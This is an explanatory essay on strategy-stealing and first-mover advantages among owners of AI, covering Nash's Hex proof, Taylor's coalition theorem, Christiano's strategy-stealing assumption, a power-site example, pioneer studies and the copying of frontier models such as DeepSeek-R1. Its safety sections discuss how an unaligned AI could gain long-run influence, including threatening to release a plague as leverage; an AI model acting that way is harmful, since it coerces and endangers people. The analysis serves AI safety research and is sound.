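# First-mover advantages and assets that late competitors cannot copy, among owners of AI

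## The argument that a rival's strategy can always be copied

A first-mover advantage is a gain that comes from acting earlier than others, not from acting better. Owners of AI, meaning the people, companies and states whose aims AI systems serve, might gain one by taking the best sites for data centres, buying up a sole supplier's output, winning users who then stay, or using AI to build better AI before anyone else does. How long the lead lasts depends on how other owners can respond. One argument is that an owner who falls behind can copy the leader's strategy and should then do about as well as anyone else with the same resources. AI safety researchers call this argument strategy-stealing, after a proof about a board game.

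### The proof for Hex

Two players, White and Black, play Hex on a rhombus made of hexagonal tiles. They take turns colouring one blank tile, and White goes first. White wins by linking two opposite sides of the board with an unbroken path of white tiles, Black by linking the other two sides in black. The Danish poet and engineer Piet Hein invented the game in 1942. The mathematician John Nash rediscovered it in 1948 and found a short argument that White can always win on a board with equal sides. Björner, Matoušek and Ziegler (2014), in *Using Brouwer's fixed point theorem*, give it in roughly these steps:

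1. No game of Hex ends in a draw. Once the board is full, either a white path joins White's sides or a black path joins Black's, because the only way to shut one player out completely is to build a path for the other.
2. One of the players therefore has a winning strategy, a rule of play that wins against every possible reply. To see why, reason back from the full boards, each of which has a winner. If the player about to move has some move into a position from which that player can force a win, then that player can force a win already. If there is no such move, the opponent can. Repeating this leads all the way back to the empty board.
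3. Suppose that Black is the one with the winning strategy.
4. White can then colour any tile at all, ignore it from then on, and use Black's strategy as if Black had started. The board and the rules look the same from both sides, so the strategy works for White too. If it ever calls for the tile that White already holds, White colours some other tile, since an extra tile never harms the player who has it.
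5. Both players would now be certain to win, which cannot happen. So Black has no winning strategy, and by step 2 White must have one.

This argument does not show where White should put the first tile. On the usual board of eleven tiles a side, working backwards as in step 2 would mean sorting about 2 × 10³⁵ full boards before starting on the unfinished ones. People worked out winning play by hand for boards of up to five tiles a side, and computer searches have since done so for boards of up to nine.

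Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, asked whether a cleverer method could turn such proofs into actual moves. They studied a broad class of games, including Hex, in which two players take turns claiming items from a common pool and the winning combinations are the same for both, up to a relabelling. Finding a winning first move in an arbitrary game of this class is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and so almost certainly beyond any efficient method. This holds even for games that cannot end in a draw. Some games in the class are still easy. For example, when players claim links in a network and race to complete a fully connected cluster, all the opening moves are equivalent, so any of them will do. Similarly, an owner of AI may have good reason to believe that a strategy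 as good as the leader's exists, but have no practical way of finding it.

In Hex, only White, who moves first, can steal a strategy. Black cannot, because Black never has the spare tile. Both players see the same board, know the same rules and have the same kind of move available, yet Black loses if White plays perfectly. (Many players compensate with a swap rule, which lets Black take over White's position after seeing the opening tile.) On its own, Nash's argument shows the advantage of moving first, and the optimistic conclusion for latecomers needs a different piece of mathematics.

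### Taylor's result on coalitions

The AI alignment researcher Jessica Taylor supplied it in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her games, each of *n* players submits one action, and player *i* receives a share sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ) of a fixed prize, where X is an unknown fact about the environment that may affect the outcome. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1, which makes the game "unit-sum". The game is symmetric if exchanging the players' actions exchanges their shares, so that no player's position gives them an advantage. A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together, and its policy is a probability distribution over those joint choices.

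Her main theorem is about a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1. If the coalition knows the other coalitions' policies, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever X turns out to be.

The proof is easiest to see with 100 players, 99 of them in a coalition and one outside it, so that k is 100. The coalition looks up the probabilities with which the outsider picks each action, and each of its 99 members independently draws an action from those probabilities. All 100 players now choose their actions in the same way, and the rules are the same for each of them, so each can expect a hundredth of the prize and the coalition can expect 99 hundredths. If the outsiders are a group acting together, the majority splits into groups of that size, and each group copies the outsiders' joint policy.

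To do this, the majority must know the outsiders' policy, but not which action they will draw from it. It needs to coordinate only within each small group, so it doesn't have to coordinate better than its opponents. It also doesn't need a good estimate of X.

Minorities get no such protection. Taylor proves this with a game in which everyone names a number from 1 to k, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. If a majority picks a number at random and all name it, that number is always the most popular. Outsiders guess it only one time in k, so with k at 1,000 they can expect at most a thousandth of the prize between them. Her theorems therefore guarantee nothing to an owner with, say, a fifth of the world's resources, however well it copies.

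Even for majorities, the guarantee does not rise smoothly with the coalition's size. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that the guarantee cannot be improved, because in some symmetric games a coalition of just under two thirds of the players can get no more than half the prize.

Taylor herself raised a more practical difficulty, which is that what an agent should do to gain resources depends on its own circumstances, such as its location. An action in the model therefore has to represent something like a method for turning an agent's circumstances into a plan, and she did not know how to interpret another agent's policy as such a method in order to copy it. The model also leaves out time. Each player submits a single action and these actions determine the shares, so no player can be early or late.

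### Christiano's assumption

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, built on this in a 2019 blog post, *The strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose an unaligned AI, one whose goals its makers did not intend, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans split into 99 groups with 1% each, and each group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI. Humans would then keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future.

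The argument depends on its middle condition, the strategy-stealing assumption, which gives Christiano's paper its title. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for. An AI that wants paperclips can put steel to use immediately. People do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need money, land, energy and knowledge that will still be useful once they decide. The assumption is that waiting to decide puts them at little disadvantage.

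Christiano admits that he has no clean argument that a rival's strategy can always be copied, so he considers different kinds of strategy in turn. Gathering resources seems to him the easiest kind to copy, because an aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned one does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". Preferring to work with people of similar values is a strategy that others can copy only if their own values are at least as common, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the reverse. Copying is harder still in a parliament with obscure rules, where a skilled operator can favour one set of values through manoeuvres that nobody else can reproduce. The remedy there, if there is one, is for the group as a whole to keep the option of setting up a different parliament.

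Christiano told Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals who had asked about this in the comments, that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to find its strategy. He does not mean that anyone would watch a rival and imitate it. Secrecy is therefore less of an obstacle than the word "stealing" suggests, because two equally able searchers should come up with equally good plans.

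The post then lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Christiano puts AI alignment first and thinks it the most important: if clever AIs inevitably want paperclips, then building a clever AI is a good strategy only for someone who wants paperclips too. Another is human fragility. An AI that does not depend on living people could threaten to release a plague, and its human opponents would have no equivalent threat. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter, sorted most of the list under a few causes:

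- Some goals are intrinsically easier to pursue than others, for instance because it is easier to check progress towards them.
- The real world is not unit-sum, so a threat to destroy value can work as a bargaining tool.
- People want other things besides influence, such as staying alive and staying sane.

All of these are differences between one set of goals and another. None of the eleven is simply that somebody was first to take a position only one party can hold. Christiano does consider that colonising space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but he sets this aside because human decisions shift the date by decades, while astronomical events take billions of years. That is a reason to think the total will hardly change, but it does not settle who gets which part of it.

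In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai asked whether "resources" included strategic locations, reputations and technologies with long lead times, and whether an owner might fail to see their value until too late. Christiano answered that an owner who expected other agents' resources to prove more useful would want its own AI to do what the others were doing. Wei Dai replied with an example from chess. A player facing a superhuman program may see that it is taking the better squares, but be unable to do anything about it unless he lets a program of his own choose every move. Wei Dai was describing owners who insist on steering and so plan worse than their rivals, but the example applies equally well to an owner who starts late.

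Christiano concludes that the assumption is not really true, but is a good enough approximation for people to act as if it were. Of the 23 readers of the post who recorded a probability for that claim, 18 put it below 50%, and the median was 28%. They were a small and self-selected group, so their answers show only that the question was open among people who had thought about it.

### Owners who start at different dates

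Much of the doubt about the assumption concerns whether people can get AI systems to do what they want. If they can, and every AI faithfully serves its owner, Christiano's chief worry disappears, leaving a contest among owners who differ in their aims and in when they start. A growth maximiser puts everything into gaining more resources, while a human-centred owner also wants people to live well and has to spend something on that. Suppose two owners have equally capable AIs, but one starts three years later. If this late copier runs the same search for a good strategy and finds the same answer, can it still carry out that strategy?

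Whether a competitor's strategy can be copied depends largely on what it requires. Many people can use a non-rival good, such as a recipe, at once without making it less useful to anyone else. Designs and algorithms are non-rival. If one person is using a rival good, such as a parking space, others cannot. Sites and computer chips are rival. So are tiles in Hex, and Black cannot simply repeat White's moves because White already holds those tiles.

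First-mover advantages can rest on either kind of good, and many are modest. A stallholder who reaches the market at dawn gets the corner pitch and sells more apples that day, though her apples are no better than anyone else's. Somebody else may take the pitch the next morning. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND, distinguishes temporary gains of this sort from leads that reinforce themselves. A decisive economic advantage is the extreme case, in which economic feedback widens the lead until the follower can no longer restore the balance. The stallholder would be moving towards one if each day's extra takings paid for another pitch.

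A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one or a few suppliers control and that others cannot quickly bypass. The only bridge to an island is an example. The islanders could run ferries instead, but until they have bought boats and built a landing stage, whoever controls the bridge decides what reaches the shops.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. A playground equivalent would be a child so strong that all the others together could not overrule her. She could make the rules of every game and forbid the others to practise, so knowing how she got so strong would no longer help them.

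## Which assets a late competitor can and cannot duplicate

A strategy usually combines non-rival knowledge, which many firms can use at once, with rival assets that the leader holds. The knowledge can spread widely. Asmussen (2015), in *Strategic Factor Markets, Scale-Free Resources, and Economic Performance*, gives the example of ARM, a British company that designs computer chips and licenses its designs to other firms. ARM had licensed its technology to 191 companies, and in 2012 and 2013 Apple and Samsung sold competing phones built around the same ARM processor design.

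The economist Paul Romer's 1990 theory of growth rests on the fact that ideas are non-rival. A firm that wants to double its output needs a second factory and a second set of workers, but both factories can use the same design. Sites, orbits and the output of sole suppliers are rival. If one owner has bought a sole supplier's whole output, a late competitor can't buy any, even if it understands why the purchase was a good idea.

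The owner of a design can patent it or keep it secret, but this protection often doesn't last long. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) reviews the evidence, including the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65% of what the pioneer had spent, and that they duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. Mansfield also found that the details of new products and processes tended to leak within a year of a product's launch. Details can leak when employees change jobs, engineers take rivals' products apart, or customers talk.

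A latecomer that acquires the leader's new technology may still not catch up. In Asmussen's model, one firm has lower production costs than another and both can buy a new technology, which closes the gap only if it makes the leader's old advantage obsolete. Suppose the leader makes an item for 40 cents and the follower for 50. If the technology cuts each firm's costs by 5 cents, they end up at 35 and 45 cents, as far apart as before. If it replaces whatever made the leader cheaper, both end up at 35.

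### One hundred power sites

Suppose two owners, A and B, each have $700 million and equally capable AIs. A country has 100 sites with enough electricity for a data centre. Each site costs $10 million and supports one unit of output a year, and there is no cheaper way to produce a unit. A's AI works out that the best plan is to buy as many sites as possible, so at the start of year one A spends all its money on 70 sites. B starts a year later, and its AI arrives at the same plan. B follows it and buys the remaining 30 sites, which leaves it with $400 million that it cannot spend on more sites.

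B is at a disadvantage because it arrived late and sites are scarce. If A's advantage had been a design, B would have copied it on arrival and matched A's output from then on, remaining one year's output behind. The same would be true if the country had at least 140 sites, because each owner could then buy 70.

B can still use its $400 million to buy sites from A at whatever price A asks. It can also produce the same output without sites, which costs 50% more, or $15 million a unit. Or it can build new sites at the ordinary price and wait three years for them.

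| What B does | A's output a year | B's output a year | What A keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies A's plan and stops | 70 | 30 | A lead of 40 units a year |
| Buys 20 sites from A at $20 million each | 50 | 50 | $400 million of B's money |
| Buys 26 units of the substitute | 70 | 56 | A lead of 14 units a year |
| Builds 40 new sites | 70 | 70, from year five | The 120 extra units it produced while B was building |

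Buying sites from A lets B match A's output immediately, but it uses money that B might have spent on catching up elsewhere. If A sold at the $10 million per site it had paid, B could buy 40 sites and they would swap positions, with B holding 70 sites and A holding 30 sites and $400 million. A has no reason to accept that. At $40 million a site, B could afford only ten. Asmussen recounts a long-standing argument among business scholars that a buyer who has to pay the full economic value of an asset gains nothing by acquiring it. Asmussen also describes a 2013 model by Chatain in which competing firms bid more for a unique asset than they would earn from using it, because each wants to keep it from the other. A may likewise refuse every offer B can afford, to keep the sites from B.

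The substitute brings B fairly close to A in year two. To match A, B would need 40 units of it at a cost of $600 million, which would bring its total spending to $900 million against A's $700 million. An owner somewhat richer than A could therefore make up for being late. A small premium would harm B much less. At $11 million a unit, B would reach 66.

If the owners consume their output, B can match A's annual output in year five by building more sites. By then A has produced 280 units in four years and B has produced 90 in three. B's total stays 190 units behind, but A's owners have only had more to consume in the early years. If instead each unit earns $2 million and the owners invest their earnings in more sites, A has had $380 million more than B to invest, enough for another 38 sites, and B does not catch up in year five.

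### Four tests

B's prospects turned on four questions, which apply to anything a leader might hold:

1. Is the asset unique, or at least so scarce that the leader's share leaves too little for others? With 140 sites, being late cost B one year's output. With 100 it cost B 40 sites as well, and with only 70 B would have had none.
2. How long does it take to build another? Each year of building puts B a further 40 units behind. If new sites took ten years instead of three, B would be 470 units behind by the time it matched A's yearly output.
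3. Is there a substitute, and how much more does it cost?
4. Can a latecomer buy in? Somebody has to be willing to sell, at a price that leaves the buyer better off.

A non-replicable asset is one that a late competitor cannot build, buy or replace with a substitute in time for it to matter. A unique asset does not meet this definition if competitors can use a cheap substitute instead. It is harder to say how much time a latecomer has. Three years is short for rival railways, but may be very long for rival owners whose AIs improve every few months.

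### Assets that money cannot hurry

*First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) surveyed research on ordinary firms and traced the advantages of pioneers to three sources. The first is technological leadership, which a firm gains through experience or by winning a patent race. The second is reaching scarce assets before rivals do, as A did with the power sites. The third is the cost to customers of switching away from the firm they started with. In 1998 Lieberman and Montgomery added network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people use it. They count raw materials and locations among the scarce assets, but think a place in customers' minds may be the most important.

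Locations are sometimes for sale, but *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) examines assets that nobody sells, so firms have to accumulate them. A business school known for teaching cannot buy a reputation for research, and a manufacturer cannot buy its dealers' loyalty. The paper compares accumulating these assets to filling a bathtub. A firm can open the tap at once by spending more on research, but its stock of knowledge rises gradually, and some of it leaks away as it goes out of date.

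A late competitor often cannot substitute money for time. Dierickx and Cool tell the story of an American who asks a British lord how he got such a gorgeous lawn. The visitor can manage the good soil, the finest seed, the fertiliser and the daily watering, but then he has to "keep it up for five centuries". Spending twice as much for half as long doesn't produce the same lawn. The same is true of knowledge, since crash research programmes typically achieve less than programmes that spend the same money more slowly. If B could open its new power sites in one year by tripling its budget, the three-year delay would be only another expense, but extra spending cannot remove the delay for an asset that builds up like the lawn.

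A large stock of an asset can make it easier to add more. Firms that already know a great deal, for example, are often better placed to make the next discovery. Sometimes a late competitor is held back because it lacks a different asset. Many product ideas come from customers, so a company without a service network may find it harder to build up technical knowledge. And sometimes even the owner of an asset can't explain how it came about, so competitors don't know how to copy it.

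Erosion helps the latecomer. Every asset of this kind decays unless its owner maintains it, and Dierickx and Cool think it is extremely hard to keep a lead in an asset that decays quickly and cannot be built faster by spending more. The leader may still stay ahead if it can replace its losses at lower cost than anyone else.

Rivals can also find ways to compete without needing an asset that the first mover has. Xerox had an extensive network for servicing its photocopiers. Canon designed low-end and mid-range copiers that needed much less servicing, so part of Xerox's network lost its value.

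Dierickx and Cool also argue that an asset firms can freely buy and sell gives nobody a lasting lead, because rivals can buy it too. The power sites met this condition in year one, but by year two the only seller is B's competitor. A market with many sellers protects latecomers, but an early buyer may be able to remove that protection by buying up the supply.

A published comment on *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage* points out that the cost of building an asset slowly has to be weighed against the asset's value. In the paper's example of a lord's lawn, five centuries of gardeners' wages reduce what the lord gained by starting early, but they don't help an American who wants the same lawn get it any sooner.

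### How often pioneers kept their markets

*Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) tested the belief that the first firm into a market tends to keep it. Earlier studies had typically asked existing market leaders whether they had been first, a method that misses any pioneer that has gone out of business. Those studies credited pioneers with about 30% of sales in their categories. Golder and Tellis instead searched 1,500 articles from 25 publications, along with 275 books, to identify the firms that had come first in products such as colas, nappies and copiers, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (1996). Across 36 product categories, 47% of the pioneers had failed, compared with 8% of the firms that led their markets early on.

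One critic told the newspaper that the 47% failure rate was too high, since many start-ups disappear because they are sold at a profit. Lieberman and Montgomery object to some of Golder and Tellis's classifications, such as treating Xerox as a follower in copiers when it could equally count as the pioneer of plain-paper copiers. Other research on survival is mixed. One review found no link between order of entry and long-term survival, while a study of foreign firms in China found that early arrivals faced less risk.

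Pioneers win larger market shares, even in businesses that are easy to enter. Among money market funds, Lieberman and Montgomery report average shares of 29.2% for the first firm to enter, 19.2% for the second and 5.7% for the third. But the gains tend to wear off. Boulding and Christen found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less profitable after that. Competitors have also become quicker to respond. Agarwal and Gort studied 46 major product innovations and found that the average wait before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years at the start of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for innovations introduced between 1967 and 1986.

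Pioneers fare worst where products improve quickly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* examined 36 product categories and found that pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants benefited most from newer technology. Samsung avoided this problem in memory chips. The first firm to sell each new generation of chips earned high profits, and Samsung used those profits to be first with the next generation.

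The figures on failure are a reasonable guide when an owner's lead is a product, which followers can take apart and improve on, but a poorer guide when the lead is power sites. A competitor's better idea doesn't make a site obsolete, and if A fails as a business, whoever buys its assets gets the 70 sites.

It's also hard to tell whether being first caused a pioneer's success. A firm may enter a market first because it is unusually capable, in which case it might have done well even if it had entered later. Lieberman and Montgomery recommend being suspicious of claims about first-mover advantage that don't name a mechanism that could produce it.

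### Replies on behalf of the assumption

This example does not refute Christiano's assumption. He assumes only that an equally good strategy exists, not that copying will work at any date, and B did have a strategy as good as A's, which was to start a year earlier. His assumption also compares groups of similar size, and A and B are no longer the same size by year two, when good sites are worth much more than A paid for them.

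That defence is sound, but it offers little to an owner who is already late. In the discussion under his post, Christiano explained that he meant strategy-stealing as an assumption made for the sake of argument, for instance to show that a particular approach to alignment would turn out acceptably. Wei Dai thought it might be better to treat strategy-stealing as a goal and work to make the assumption true, but only if the goal is not too hard to reach. Otherwise, he wrote, it would make more sense to seek an advantage big enough to stop anybody from creating unaligned AIs, or to get the world's governments to do so together.

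An unsigned blog post, *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, distinguishes between failing to understand a rival's strategy and understanding it but being unable to carry it out. B had only the second problem. The post's remedy, which is close to Christiano's, is to copy how a rival thinks instead of its sequence of actions. An AI planning from B's own position in year two would not have stopped at 30 sites. It would have compared ways of spending the other $400 million and perhaps combined them, using the substitute while the new sites were under construction. B would still have been behind its rival, but by less.

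A majority can respond to a first mover by making rules instead of copying it. Suppose one owner, A, holds 70 of a country's 100 sites and most people object. They can pass a law that caps every owner at 50, which forces A to sell 20 sites to B, the only possible buyer, on terms A no longer controls. Taylor's theorem for large coalitions relies only on copying, so a majority that can also make rules may do better than it guarantees. But people have to notice what is happening and agree on a response in time. A minority could buy its sites quietly under many names or, in the worst case, strike too suddenly for anyone to respond. B cannot use this strategy on its own, since it has no more power to make rules than A has.

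An early position protects whoever holds it, including people with good aims. Suppose A is a human-centred owner who spends a fifth of its output on improving people's lives, and B is a growth maximiser that reinvests everything. There are 100 sites, each producing one unit a year. If A starts early and takes 70 sites, it has 56 units a year left to invest, against B's 30. If they had split the sites evenly, A would have had 40 to B's 50 and would gradually have fallen behind. A's early start therefore lets it pursue its aims without falling behind. But if B takes the 70 sites first, it has 70 units to invest and A has 24.

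People who want human-centred owners to do well have no general reason to wish that every position were easy to copy, because they care about who gets there first. Unfortunately, every other owner can reason the same way, which gives them all a reason to grab sites before they have any use for them.

### Wei Dai's button game

The owners in the example were competing for 100 sites, and a site that one of them gained was a site the other lost. Wei Dai has described a small game in which the players' interests are not so neatly opposed. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win, and they care about the outcomes differently:

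| Outcome | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, surrender, or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B gets the same three options, and pressing the button now gives B a 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

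On its turn, B can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from passing, and nothing from surrendering, so B will press. A can foresee this. If A passes, it has a 60% chance of getting 2, or 1.2 on average. If A presses, it can expect 1.8. If it surrenders, it gets 2 for certain. A therefore surrenders at once, and B wins without pressing.

A had the same button as B, with the same odds. It could have copied B's readiness to press, but that would have left it worse off. A loses because it values B's victory at two thirds of its own. If B's victory were worth less than 1.8 to A, A would press. Taylor's theorems do not apply here because the game is not unit-sum, since the payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose.

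The order of moves also matters, because both players do better when A goes first and gives way. If B moved first and passed, A would also pass, because an even chance of 3 or 2 is worth 2.5 to it, more than pressing or surrendering. B would then expect only 1.5, so it presses immediately for an expected 1.8. That leaves A with an expected 1.2 and creates a 40% chance that both players lose.

Human-centred owners may well resemble player A in the game. An owner who mainly wants people to live well would probably rather see a competitor win than see everything destroyed, and a competitor who doesn't mind the risk can exploit that. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that real situations may be closer to unit-sum, because once people have solved alignment, those who care mostly about the long run are competing for resources whose total is nearly fixed. Wei Dai answered that large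 wars could destroy much of those resources, and that the possibility of war gives an advantage to whoever can credibly threaten it. He thinks negotiation doesn't solve this, since A has to give way in the game even though nobody takes the risky action. Another participant thought that people who bring up strategy-stealing seldom assume that it holds, and mostly want to find the specific reasons it fails in a given situation and how much those reasons matter.

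## Copying frontier AI models

In the power-site example, a leader whose advantage was a design kept only the output it had produced before the follower arrived. Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, are fairly close to that case. A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the model on text. The training methods are non-rival, but the training chips are not, so a copier needs its own chips.

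### DeepSeek-R1

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. According to Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, OpenAI let users of its o1 models see only a brief and possibly unreliable summary of those steps. Four months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which works in a similar way, shows every step, and has weights that anyone can download. DeepSeek compared R1 with the December version of o1 in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). Some of the scores, in per cent:

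| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Editing code in several languages (Aider) | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 47.0 | 30.1 |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. In *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* (2025), Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 11 results for both o1 and R1, and o1 did better on six. He still thought o1 was probably better overall, since developers tend to publish results that favour their own models.

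DeepSeek could see from o1 that training a model to reason at length worked, but OpenAI had not shown it how. DeepSeek supplied a method of its own, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

1. Start from V3-Base, a model that DeepSeek had trained on web pages and e-books.
2. Give it 32 problems that a program can check, such as sums with a definite answer, and have it write 16 answers to each.
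3. Reward an answer if the result is right and the layout is correct. Nobody grades the reasoning.
4. Compare each reward with the average for the same problem, and adjust the weights so that the better answers become more likely.
5. Repeat this 10,400 times.

In step 4, the program subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and all have the correct layout, each right answer counts for about +1.7 and each wrong one for about −0.6. This training raised the model's score on the mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began mixing English and Chinese in ways that were hard to read, so DeepSeek added thousands of example solutions and further rounds of training to produce R1.

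Earlier methods relied on people writing out examples of reasoning for the AI to imitate, and DeepSeek showed that much of that work was unnecessary. Erdil points out that most of the other ingredients came from DeepSeek's own work during 2024, and that most of the difficulty was in getting a good, cheap base model. So DeepSeek was a late copier, but it had already built most of what it needed.

### What the training cost leaves out

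The commonly cited training cost of $5.576 million is for V3, the base model for R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that this covers only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 hours, or $294,000, excluding preparatory experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model and different chips. Neither figure includes salaries.

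Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the cost of training V3, but Erdil found no evidence of this. Training should take about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, given the model's size and the amount of training text. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips could have done that in the stated 55 days while running at about 23% of their theoretical speed, which is unimpressive but plausible. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed no better but took 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times as many as V3, on superior chips.

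DeepSeek did save money, but a competitor with $6 million could not have made R1. Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), Chinese companies that can draw on others' discoveries, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The cost of the final run is roughly what a competitor would need to repeat R1 if it already had DeepSeek's complete recipe.

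### How the knowledge travels

DeepSeek published much of that recipe. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), one researcher said that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on training language models by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method in the steps above. But DeepSeek disclosed almost nothing about the practice problems and checking programs it used, according to a reader quoted in thezvi's *On DeepSeek's r1*.

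Developers can sometimes reconstruct what a paper leaves out. Ho gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. He also suggests that one company's success prompts others to work on something they might have thought impossible, as happened after o1.

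Researchers also spread knowledge when they change jobs or gossip. Leading companies probably gain at least as much from this as their followers do. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, a smaller French company, but many others have moved from universities to the richest firms. Ho estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

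A third channel is the release of weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model without knowing how it was trained. A developer cannot take back weights it has released, but it can keep its next model closed, and Ho reports that Meta and Alibaba have both shown signs of doing so. The leaders can also use any advance in an open model, which limits how much openness helps the followers catch up.

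### Distillation

Distillation is training one model on another's outputs. DeepSeek distilled its own model, R1, into six smaller ones. It started from models that Alibaba and Meta had released and trained them on 800,000 worked answers, most of them from R1. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9%.

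This takes little data. Ho estimates about 4 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to train V3, although the smaller models had already had their basic training. If a limited number of worked answers can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner, a company has good reason to hide its model's reasoning. Erdil thinks this may be why OpenAI kept o1's reasoning steps secret.

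Press reports in January 2025 claimed that OpenAI's researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. In its supplement, DeepSeek says that it did not intentionally include such material in V3's basic training, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek could not simply have collected o1's full reasoning for R1 to imitate, because users could not see it.

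The complaints became more specific in 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. Google has long complained that competitors send its models large numbers of prompts to extract their reasoning, according to Briefly's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. These allegations come from competitors with a commercial interest in stopping the practice, and even if true, they do not show how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation.

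Ho tried to estimate how much distillation can help a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power, though he acknowledges that his evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, using a process that included distillation. From this and similar cases, he guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it. The investment firm Sequoia Capital reaches a similar view in *America's Open-Model Paradox*. It credits Chinese developers with strong researchers and models of their own, and thinks distillation shortens the expensive last stretch of development.

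A follower who learned the leader's methods on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with them, while the leader kept improving its own models. Distillation also needs a better model to learn from, so it cannot by itself put the follower ahead.

### How far behind the copies are

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed model from 1 January to 28 May 2026. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. They defined each day's lag as the time since the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly ahead of that day's best open-weight model.

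The average lag depends on how "significantly" is defined. The index is uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated it many times from random resamples of the test results. They counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. When they required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it appeared on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025, so by the stricter rule Kimi was at least five months behind.

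Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The increase since then is smaller than the difference between the two rules, so it is weak evidence that the lag is growing. Over a longer period, the lag has shrunk. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of the WeirdML benchmark, found that open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

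The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked at hacking ability in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways:

- On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.
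- In a simulated company network, the models had to carry out an attack of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier even then.

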